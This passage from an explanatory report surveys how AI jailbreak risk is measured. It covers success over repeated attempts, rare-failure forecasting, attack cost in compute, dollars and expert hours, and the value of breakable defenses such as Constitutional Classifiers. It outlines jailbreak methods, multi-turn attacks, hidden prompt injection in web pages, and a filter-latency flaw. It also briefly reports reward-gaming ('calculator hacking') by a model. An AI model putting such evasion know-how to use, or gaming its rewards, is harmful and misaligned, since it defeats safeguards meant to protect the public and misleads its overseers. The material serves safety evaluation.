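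where α comes from the fitted curve and is smaller when more of the requests are very resistant. For example, if 100 attempts break 60% of the requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts should break about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three automated attacks on two older models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which calculates the rate at 1,000 attempts directly from each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the simpler method assumes that no attempt can succeed, although the true chance may be one in 500 per attempt.

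The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than a model trained to write attacks, but it overtook the model by the fifteenth.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A safety test may contain a thousand requests, while widely used models receive billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. The model gives one harmful reply a day on average, but a test with a thousand requests would almost certainly find none.

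In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a small test. They measured each request's "elicitation probability", p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses may have a p slightly above zero. They then forecast how the largest p in a group of requests grows as the group gets larger.

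Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that, among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

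Put another way, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks −log p for the riskiest one by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. The forecast is then 10⁻² for 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and probably saw no failure should expect real use to include a request that works one time in ten. (These numbers are invented.)

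Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with automatically written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 requests and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

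The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. A developer could use such a forecast as a warning but not as a precise estimate.

To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which is far lower than the probability that it would give some useful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword that indicated a useful answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

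The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues say that real attackers may adapt to the model, which they did not test. The forecast therefore covers more attempts of a similar kind, but not new kinds of attack.

Angell and colleagues try to replace the fixed sentence with a direct estimate of harmful replies. Repeating a request raises the chance of at least one harmful reply, even without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests when each was sent once, and gave at least one to 74.0% of them when each was sent 10,000 times. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so a test with one reply per request would have missed the difference between the models.

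Some of the increase may come from the automatic judge's mistakes. If it flags one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, a request that never gets a harmful reply still has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 10,000 replies. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and the problem is worse for any measure that counts a request as broken after a single success among many attempts.

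Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the real model, that reply counts as a thousandth of a success. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's internal values, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

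They also found that ordinary rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low for other wordings of the same request.

Any estimate of how often a rare failure occurs depends on which requests the tester assumes the model will receive. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that red teaming finds extreme failures by searching for them, so it can't measure how common they are. They define a fixed random source of prompts and estimate the probability of a severe failure in stages. If a tenth of the prompts exceed a mild threshold, a tenth of those exceed a stricter one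 and a tenth of those exceed the strictest, the probability of a severe failure is one in 1,000.

Eshra and colleagues tested this on replies that were far too long or repetitive, not on misuse. Their estimates varied substantially across models and prompt sources. They describe the estimates as reference measures for comparing models, not as predictions of what users will see.

### When can two success rates be compared?

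Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that an ASR estimates an underlying quantity. In their view, comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They ask testers to state what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker knows and can do.

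One of their examples is a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, with the gradient attack GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

For their own attack, Huang and colleagues generated 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the request counted as broken if the judge found that reply harmful. For GCG, they generated one reply per request. The 89% therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 replies is harmful, and the 31% estimates how often a single reply is.

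If every reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. An attack with a true rate of 1% per reply could therefore score higher than one with a rate of 31% that got fewer attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival under a new treatment but three-year survival under the old one. They suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well. The published figures aren't enough to tell which attack is better.

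They then repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, so the settings had not made the average reply more harmful. The overall success rate rose because they counted the most harmful of many varied replies.

They also tried the simplest possible attack, sending plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier large comparison of jailbreaks, the best method had a success rate of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but they support the demand that a new jailbreak beat plain repetition.

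Two rates can also mislead when the number of attempts is the same. If α now stands for the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. It makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, however, so one scores 46% and the other 60%.

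The requests used to test attacks may not represent the harm they are meant to measure. The same large comparison reported that attacks did especially well on "political activities", a category OpenAI's rules restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the comparison's ten requests in that category and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven might, and answering two would not, so a high score on these requests is weak evidence about safety.

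Their argument doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for an example of a failure, where the success rate doesn't matter.

### The case for the worst attack

Jones and colleagues forecast whether any request will work because a single successful attack can be catastrophic when the stakes are high. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeded, the average success rate would be 0.001%.

Attackers also choose what to send and can share what works. Suppose 10,000 people each try a different jailbreak and one succeeds. The ASR is 0.01%, but that average covers only attempts made before people knew what worked. If the person who succeeded publishes the jailbreak, the other 9,999 can use it the next day.

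### The case for the average

Many harms grow with the number of harmful replies. If people ask a chatbot for a million harassing messages a day, reducing its compliance from 2% to 1% prevents 10,000 of them, even if a skilled attacker can still get any message they want. Most users phrase a request in an ordinary way and may give up after a refusal, so a worst-case test would miss most of the benefit.

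Developers can also check an average against what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and after release OpenAI measures the same share in real use.

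Researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of bad behavior. Their forecasts of how often each kind would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts had the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from conversations that had previously caused failures. A collection of difficult prompts may therefore be a poor guide to behavior in ordinary use.

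The method still made large errors. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, it was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although it was usually more accurate where rates had changed substantially. The sample also left out business customers and programmers who connect to the model directly. Williams and colleagues say that stress tests remain crucial for rare, severe failures.

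Testers can never observe the true worst case. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the highest success rate testers find generally rises as they try more attacks. A company that searches harder will therefore tend to report a worse result than a careless competitor with the same model. Two worst-case results are comparable only if the testers had similar skill, access and effort.

### Which harms call for which measure?

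For harms that come mostly from ordinary use, such as encouraging self-harm or answering with a slur, the developer needs the average rate of each kind of harm in real conversations. Multiplying that rate by the number of conversations gives the expected number of harmful replies, and the developer can use a forecast like the one by Jones and colleagues to anticipate rarer ones.

A fraudster who wants a convincing scam message can keep trying and recognize a good one, so the developer should report success within k attempts and choose k based on the threat model. If the service closes suspicious accounts after about 20 attempts and new accounts are hard to get, success within 20 attempts matters more than success within 10,000.

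For prompt injection, risk should be read from the most successful attack in a set. Someone who hides instructions in a web page has to choose the wording in advance, but thousands of agents may then read it. An attack that works on 5% of them can do a lot of damage, even if the average attack works on almost none.

Models that could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon should be tested against the worst attack, but one harmful answer may not be enough to build such a weapon. Suppose an attacker needs 50 correct answers and each attempt has a 1% chance of producing one. The attacker would need 5,000 attempts on average, and would also have to recognize which answers are correct. With a reliable universal jailbreak, about 50 attempts would be enough. Developers should test mainly for universal jailbreaks, and for any single answer that would be dangerous by itself. If testers find no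 universal jailbreak, the developer should report how much effort they put into the search, since nobody can prove that none exists.

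## How can the cost of an attack be measured?

Counting successes within a fixed number of attempts does not account for the computing each attempt needs, which can be dozens of times greater for one kind of attack than for another. A security engineer would instead ask for the work factor, the effort needed to break the system. Researchers have estimated it for language models in computation, money and expert time.

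### Computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A model with N parameters (the numbers it learned in training) needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens of text. The count for each step of an attack includes the operations used by the target model, the judge that checks the reply and any model that writes the attacks. An attack that follows the gradient must also work backwards through the target, which takes about twice as many operations as running it forwards.

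For a target model with 7 billion parameters, writing a 250-token reply takes 2 × 7 billion × 250 = 3.5 trillion floating-point operations (3.5 TFLOPs). The gradient attack GCG tries 128 candidate wordings at every step. If each is about 100 tokens long, one step takes about 183 TFLOPs before the model writes any reply.

A risk-compute curve shows what share of requests an attacker can break with a given amount of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues raise the limit on queries from one to ten and, at each limit, plot the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request. The attack on a request stops once it succeeds, so easy requests take little computation. They then report the compute to 50% risk, which is the lowest average computation at which the attack has broken half the requests. If the attack never breaks half within ten queries, they record this value as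 infinite.

One template attack disguises each request in one of eight fixed ways, chosen at random. In a test on two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Instruct, ten steps of this attack broke 98% of HarmBench's requests on the 3-billion-parameter version and 94% on the 7-billion-parameter version. Reaching 50% risk took 13.4 TFLOPs on the smaller model and 22.8 on the larger one, which is 70% more, although the success rates differed by only four percentage points.

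Some or even all of that difference may come from the larger model's size rather than stronger safeguards. Each token it generates takes more than twice as much computation, so the measured total would rise even if the attack succeeded on the same attempt against both models. The totals also look too low to include all of the judge's computation, since a single call to the judge would take about 32 TFLOPs by the paper's own formula and average text lengths. Both totals are tiny, as one modern graphics card can do either amount of arithmetic in about a second.

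The curves are more useful for comparing attacks. The compute GCG needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold between the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and the 7-billion-parameter one, while the compute the template attack needed rose less than threefold. Extra safety training on another small model, Qwen3-4B, raised the template attack's compute from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. GCG never reached 50% risk against the original model, but it did against the safety-trained one, using 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training covered attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings of text unlike anything in that training.

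All the target models were small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters, and ten queries is a short attack. None of the attacks was designed to beat a particular defense. The study doesn't cover commercial services, where the developer runs the model and the attacker pays the price the developer sets.

### Money

The nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of attacking commercial models in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. The testers used the companies' ordinary paid interfaces, so their attacks had to get past any filters as well as the model.

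Sixty-seven building blocks for jailbreaks were collected, mostly from published papers, code collections and online forums. They include ways of framing a request, added text that discourages refusal, encodings and scripted follow-up messages, and they can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

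The test set has 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that are dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half state their harmful aim more openly. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tested on 24 others, and if it succeeded on half of those, on all 72. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

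A small OpenAI model judged whether each reply complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful information that a full answer would include. FAR.AI's staff labeled 600 replies by hand for comparison. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Both error rates were higher before a second look at the replies on which the judge and staff had disagreed. Nobody rechecked the replies on which they had agreed, so shared mistakes would have remained.

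Missing that many successes matters because a jailbreak must score at least 75% to count as universal. At the average error rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average. These misses may partly explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Filters are another likely reason, since even without a jailbreak, Grok's service blocked more than 80% of the biological requests before the model wrote anything, and Gemini's blocked more than 97%.

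The judge's errors might also differ between models. Timm and colleagues say the error rates don't affect the comparison, but the labeled replies from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no successful jailbreaks, so nobody knows how often the judge would miss one on those models.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
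|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Judging errors of this size are far too small to explain the gap between the two pairs of models. Claude's service blocked every plain request, which is the right response to this test set. But the set contains no harmless requests, so a service that refused everything would also get a perfect result, and the test doesn't measure how much legitimate chemistry or security work Claude's service also blocks.

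FAR.AI used the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails if a known or easily discovered jailbreak of these types can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that failure is inexcusable because other companies already use defenses that stop such attacks, but they don't treat a pass as proof of security. The standard has a shared set of attacks and a fixed pass mark, like a benchmark, but it supports the kind of limited claim that security engineers prefer.

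### How FAR.AI calculated the price

The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's spending on random search against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate in Appendix B what a single attacker would spend before finding the first.

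This imaginary attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half of those succeed, the attacker tests the combination on 103 requests in all, enough to be fairly sure that it is universal. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (1/w) × d,

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first test, and w is the share that pass both. The last factor, d, raises the estimate when the working jailbreaks are near-copies of each other. With invented numbers, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, one combination in ten passes the first test, one in 50 passes both, and d is 2. Each combination takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker expects to spend $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35.

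The factor d is hard to justify as part of a search cost. If one combination in 50 works, someone drawing at random will need about 50 draws, whether or not the working combinations resemble each other. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block many near-copies with one repair.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where any were found, and one for Gemini costs between $307 and $581. An attacker who skips the first test and runs every combination on 103 requests would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues also varied the other settings, which changed the prices, but Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest.

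The ranking of domains by cost is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as the cheapest domain for Grok, at $24 per jailbreak, but Appendix B lists it as the most expensive of the four, at $206. The adjustment for near-copies may explain the reversal. The announcement also claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report defines that figure as the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and neither search found a jailbreak for biology.

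### Why finding nothing gives only a lower bound

When a search finds no jailbreak, nobody can divide the spending by the number found. Timm and colleagues instead ask how common working jailbreaks could be without the search being likely to find one. If a share p of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If about 0.3% of the combinations were working jailbreaks, the search would have had a 5% chance of finding none, so a larger share is unlikely. But the search can't rule out a share of 0.3%, which would be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks among more than 100 million combinations.

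From this limit, Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 on average to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. A lucky attacker could spend much less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, one attacker in four would find a working one within the first 100 tried. The lower bound is the same for every model and domain in which the search failed, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude is harder to break than GPT. The novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case has up to $30,000 and could therefore afford to spend $14,200.

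The search used only static attacks, and even the follow-up messages were scripted in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the target's responses because running them on so many requests would cost too much, although they say such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can concentrate on one model and doesn't have to run so many requests. The $14,200 is therefore not a lower bound on the cost to an attacker who adapts to the target's responses.

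Adaptive attacks can change which model looks stronger. The network equipment maker Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker changed approach after a refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high rate with single prompts but the lowest in conversation, at about 8%. Cisco measured success rates, not cost, but a cost estimate based on fixed prompts could mislead buyers in the same way.

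The dollar figures also leave out the cost of building the toolkit, because FAR.AI counted only what it paid for access to the models and assumed an attacker who already has its software. The announcement describes the result as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct either. They cite a 2026 study in which Zhu and colleagues, unlike Nikolić and colleagues, found that the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable.

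FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct mistakes and fix weaknesses. It plans to add new models as they appear, but the July results came before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, covers newer models but reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance is 1.4% on requests about chemical weapons, which suggests an average of about 71 attempts per success. However, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that safeguards in this area weaken under sustained pressure.

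### Expert time

AISI measures how long its own red teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025) reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that this time rose about 42-fold for some models over six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The team still broke every system it tested. Davies defines a universal jailbreak as a recipe that reliably produces accurate harmful information through the many exchanges needed for a complicated project. FAR.AI uses a different test, which requires success on 75% of a fixed set of requests.

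The time also depended on the subject. Getting past safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how hard models were to break. Davies concludes that the improvement came from companies' work on safeguards and would not have come from better models alone. The difference between biology and other subjects fits that explanation, since developers have put much of their effort into biology.

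The 7 hours ended in a working jailbreak, unlike FAR.AI's $14,200. The figure also reflects human ingenuity, which the other two units don't. But hours are hard to interpret without knowing who spent them. AISI's team had worked on the problem for two years, often with the companies, and the 7 hours exclude what its members had already learned. A beginner might need months or never succeed. Testers also usually work faster when they can see which filter blocked a request.

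One measured time can also be far from typical. Suppose an expert has the same chance of succeeding each hour, however long they have already tried, and needs 7 hours on average. About 13% of such experts would succeed within the first hour. If ten of them worked separately at the same time, the first would succeed after about 42 minutes on average. A report on expert time should therefore give the time of the first success, the number of people, their experience and access, and the hours spent on failed attempts.

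Developers who use expert hours in a risk calculation need a way to convert them into an ordinary attacker's time. The red-team curve in Clymer and colleagues' safety case uses an expert's time as a cautious estimate of a novice's. This is reasonable if novices have to find their own jailbreaks, because they should be slower, but it isn't cautious if they can copy an expert's jailbreaks.

Converting expert hours to dollars doesn't make the two measures equivalent. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, 7 hours of expert work would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's bound for the models it couldn't break. The two figures describe different models and tests, but they show why the cost of random search may be a poor guide to what an expert would charge. Of the combinations FAR.AI's own expert red teamer assembled, 77% were universal against Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones.

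### When an expensive attack becomes cheap

A jailbreak is expensive to find only once. If finding it costs D, using it costs u and n people share it, each person's cost is about

D/n + u.

If 1,000 users shared a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, the discovery cost would be $14.20 each, plus whatever they pay to run the model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), a FAR.AI report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, describes a jailbreak published for the previous model that worked unchanged on the new one, so anyone who already knew about it had no discovery cost.

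Sharing a jailbreak can also shorten its useful life, because developers can find a public jailbreak and block it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known prompts to work less well for this reason, so they wrote new versions that used the same mechanisms. A criminal who sells a jailbreak to a few customers may keep it working longer than one who posts it online. The cost of each use therefore depends on how soon the developer notices the jailbreak, which none of the three units measures.

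Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The system scores jailbreaks used for cyberattacks from 0 to 3 on ease of discovery and, separately, on ease of deployment. A jailbreak that took experts weeks to find but works when pasted into a chat window would score low on discovery and high on deployment. The forum advises against relying on the draft before it is final.

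Automation can also make a measured cost outdated. An attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit needs little expertise, because the program chooses and tests the combinations. Experts spent hours building it, but anyone with a copy can use it without repeating that work. Attackers can also run the part of a search that takes the most computation on a model they control. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG on a model with half a billion parameters, then tried the resulting attacks on a different model with 8 billion. The attacks worked on 15% of the requests, and searching longer on the small model improved this only slightly. This is a weak attack, but it needed no access to the larger model's internals.

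The average compute across attacks can be much higher than a sensible attacker would need. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reaching 50% risk took 399.7 TFLOPs with GCG, 38.9 with PAIR, which uses another model to reword requests, and 22.8 with the template attack. The average is about 154, but an attacker would begin with templates. A defense that made GCG require ten times as much compute would raise the average to over 1,300 without protecting against the template attack, which most people would use.

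A measured cost can also miss easier attacks on other subjects or under other settings. In one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' models, the cost varied about fivefold between categories of harm and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime. Help Net Security reports that Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88% of Cisco's conversations with its reasoning mode off, and about half as often with it on. A developer who tests only the stronger setting would overstate the cost of attacking the weaker one.

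Attackers can also choose between companies. If Claude and Grok could give the same help, making Claude harder to break would mostly send attackers to Grok, where a universal jailbreak costs about $58 to find. Openly released models may be cheaper still to break, since Davies reports that they were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. But the weaker model has to be good enough for the attacker's purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's draft therefore gives most weight to capability gain, a form of uplift. Even a cheap jailbreak for flooding a website with traffic would score zero if the result were no better than what the black market already sells.

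## Is a defense that can be broken worth deploying?

AISI's red teamers broke every system they tested. FAR.AI failed to break two models, but this gave only a lower bound on the effort an attack would take. A developer who insists on an unbreakable safeguard will therefore never release a capable model. Developers have to decide whether a safeguard that someone will probably break is still worth deploying.

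### The case for imperfect defenses

Companies have run imperfect spam filters and malware detectors for decades. Gilmer and colleagues, who criticized image defenses for assuming unrealistic attackers, praise a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues built to catch deliberately misspelled words. A determined spammer could get past it, but many spammers at the time relied on misspellings. Where attackers have little to gain from evading detection, companies often install malware detectors that they know a motivated attacker can fool. These detectors can still catch known malware from unskilled attackers and help human experts decide what to examine first.

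Many people who try to misuse a language model have limited skill or patience. A safeguard that delays an expert by a day will stop someone who gives up after ten refusals. Delay also helps against persistent attackers, because it gives the developer time to notice them and repair the weakness.

A safeguard that sometimes fails may also be enough to stop a long project. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who needs help with many steps of a weapons project. Based on their most successful red teamer, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the project needs ten detailed answers and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). They call the model illustrative. The independence assumption favours the defender, because a jailbreak that works on one question will often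 work on the next. The attacker can also usually try again after a failure.

An attacker who breaks a defense may still get worse answers than the model normally gives. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of jailbreak that had evaded an earlier defense. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one of the jailbreaks, and 49% with the other. The researchers expect attackers to find new jailbreaks that degrade the answers less.

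### The case against

A breakable defense can lead a developer to release a more dangerous model. Anthropic's safety policy allows it to release a model with dangerous knowledge about weapons if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic hopes that the filters it announced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) will make such releases possible. If the filters then fail, the public is worse off than if the company had never built them and kept the model private. Evaluating the filters therefore requires comparing the filtered model with no release, as well as with the same model unfiltered.

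The defense also burdens honest users with refused requests, worse answers and higher running costs, even when no one is attacking.

The protection can disappear as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak, because the people the defense was supposed to stop can then copy it. Attackers without a working jailbreak can try a different company's model.

### A break-even rule

Gilmer and colleagues use a comparison of image classifiers by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow to show that whether a defense is worth deploying depends on how often attackers are present. One defended classifier made more mistakes than an ordinary one on unaltered pictures, but fewer on pictures an attacker had altered. It was the better choice only if attackers of the modeled kind would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

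The figure follows from a simple inequality. Let q be the share of inputs that come from such attackers, A the accuracy that the defense loses on ordinary inputs, and B the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. The defense reduces the total number of mistakes if

q × B > (1 − q) × A,

which is the same as q > A / (A + B). A threshold of 7.1% means that B was about 13 times as large as A. A classifier that lost 2 percentage points on ordinary pictures, for example, would have gained about 26 under attack.

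The threshold depends on how well the tester measured B. The comparison searched for harmful changes in only ten steps. If a stronger attack halved the measured gain, the threshold would rise from 7.1% to about 13%. Developers also have to compare defenses with each other. Another defended classifier in the comparison resisted attacks better than the ordinary classifier, but it was never the best choice, whatever the share of attackers.

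This version of the rule counts all mistakes equally. If a successful attack does harm H and an ordinary mistake costs M, the defense pays when

q × B × H > (1 − q) × A × M.

If one successful attack does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, the threshold in the image example falls from 7.1% to 0.0076%, or about one input in 13,000. Accounting for harm can also raise the threshold. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, losing an important email to the spam folder does more harm than letting one spam message through, so a spam filter that loses real mail is justified only when there is a lot of spam.

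When developers apply the rule to a chatbot that faces persistent attackers, B should be the share of attackers who never succeed, which may be much lower than the share of attempts that fail. If a filter stops 95% of attempts, for example, an attacker who can retry freely will get past it after 20 tries on average.

### What extra layers add

Suppose a developer uses three layers of protection, each of which would stop 90% of attacks by itself. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets through all three is

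0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But an attack that fools one layer may be unusually good at fooling the others. If it has an even chance at each of the next two, the share becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%,

which is 25 times as high. Tests of stacked safeguards have found failures less independent than designers hoped. The extra layers are still useful in this example, since a single layer would let through 10%.

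Layers tend to fail together when they work in similar ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared several filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red teamers tried to get help with weapons. Two were separate language models of different sizes. The third was a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal values that the protected model computes as it writes. The two language models' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger language model's.

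This suggests the probe catches some attacks that the larger language model misses. Combining the probe with that model stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and cost less.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of an earlier defense contributed, using a sample of prompts from their own red teaming. A model with safety training alone gave a harmful answer to about 14% of the prompts. Adding a filter on the user's input cut this to 2%, and adding another on the model's output cut it to 0.5%. The input filter let through about one in seven of the attacks that succeeded against safety training alone, and the output filter let through one in four of those that got past the input filter. Shared weaknesses could explain why the output filter let through a larger share, but it may also have been a weaker filter.

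Mistaken refusals also add up. If each of three layers wrongly blocks a different 1% of harmless requests, honest users lose 3% of theirs.

### Constitutional Classifiers

At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues tested a defense consisting of two filters around a Claude model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

The training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block. For example, they should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Other programs translate them, reword them or disguise them as known types of jailbreak, and another model writes new attacks. Anthropic trains the filters on all of these examples and on harmless requests collected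 from contractors. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 were active. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on the participants' own reports, which may be too high.

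None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Many of the best exploited the scoring, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user for a short time after the filter had triggered. A filter's protection therefore depends on how quickly the system acts on it, as well as on how well the filter is trained.

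The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference that could be due to chance, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the share of successful jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But the human red teamers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype. The cheaper method refused about 1.74% of traffic when the team applied it to the prototype's wider range of topics.

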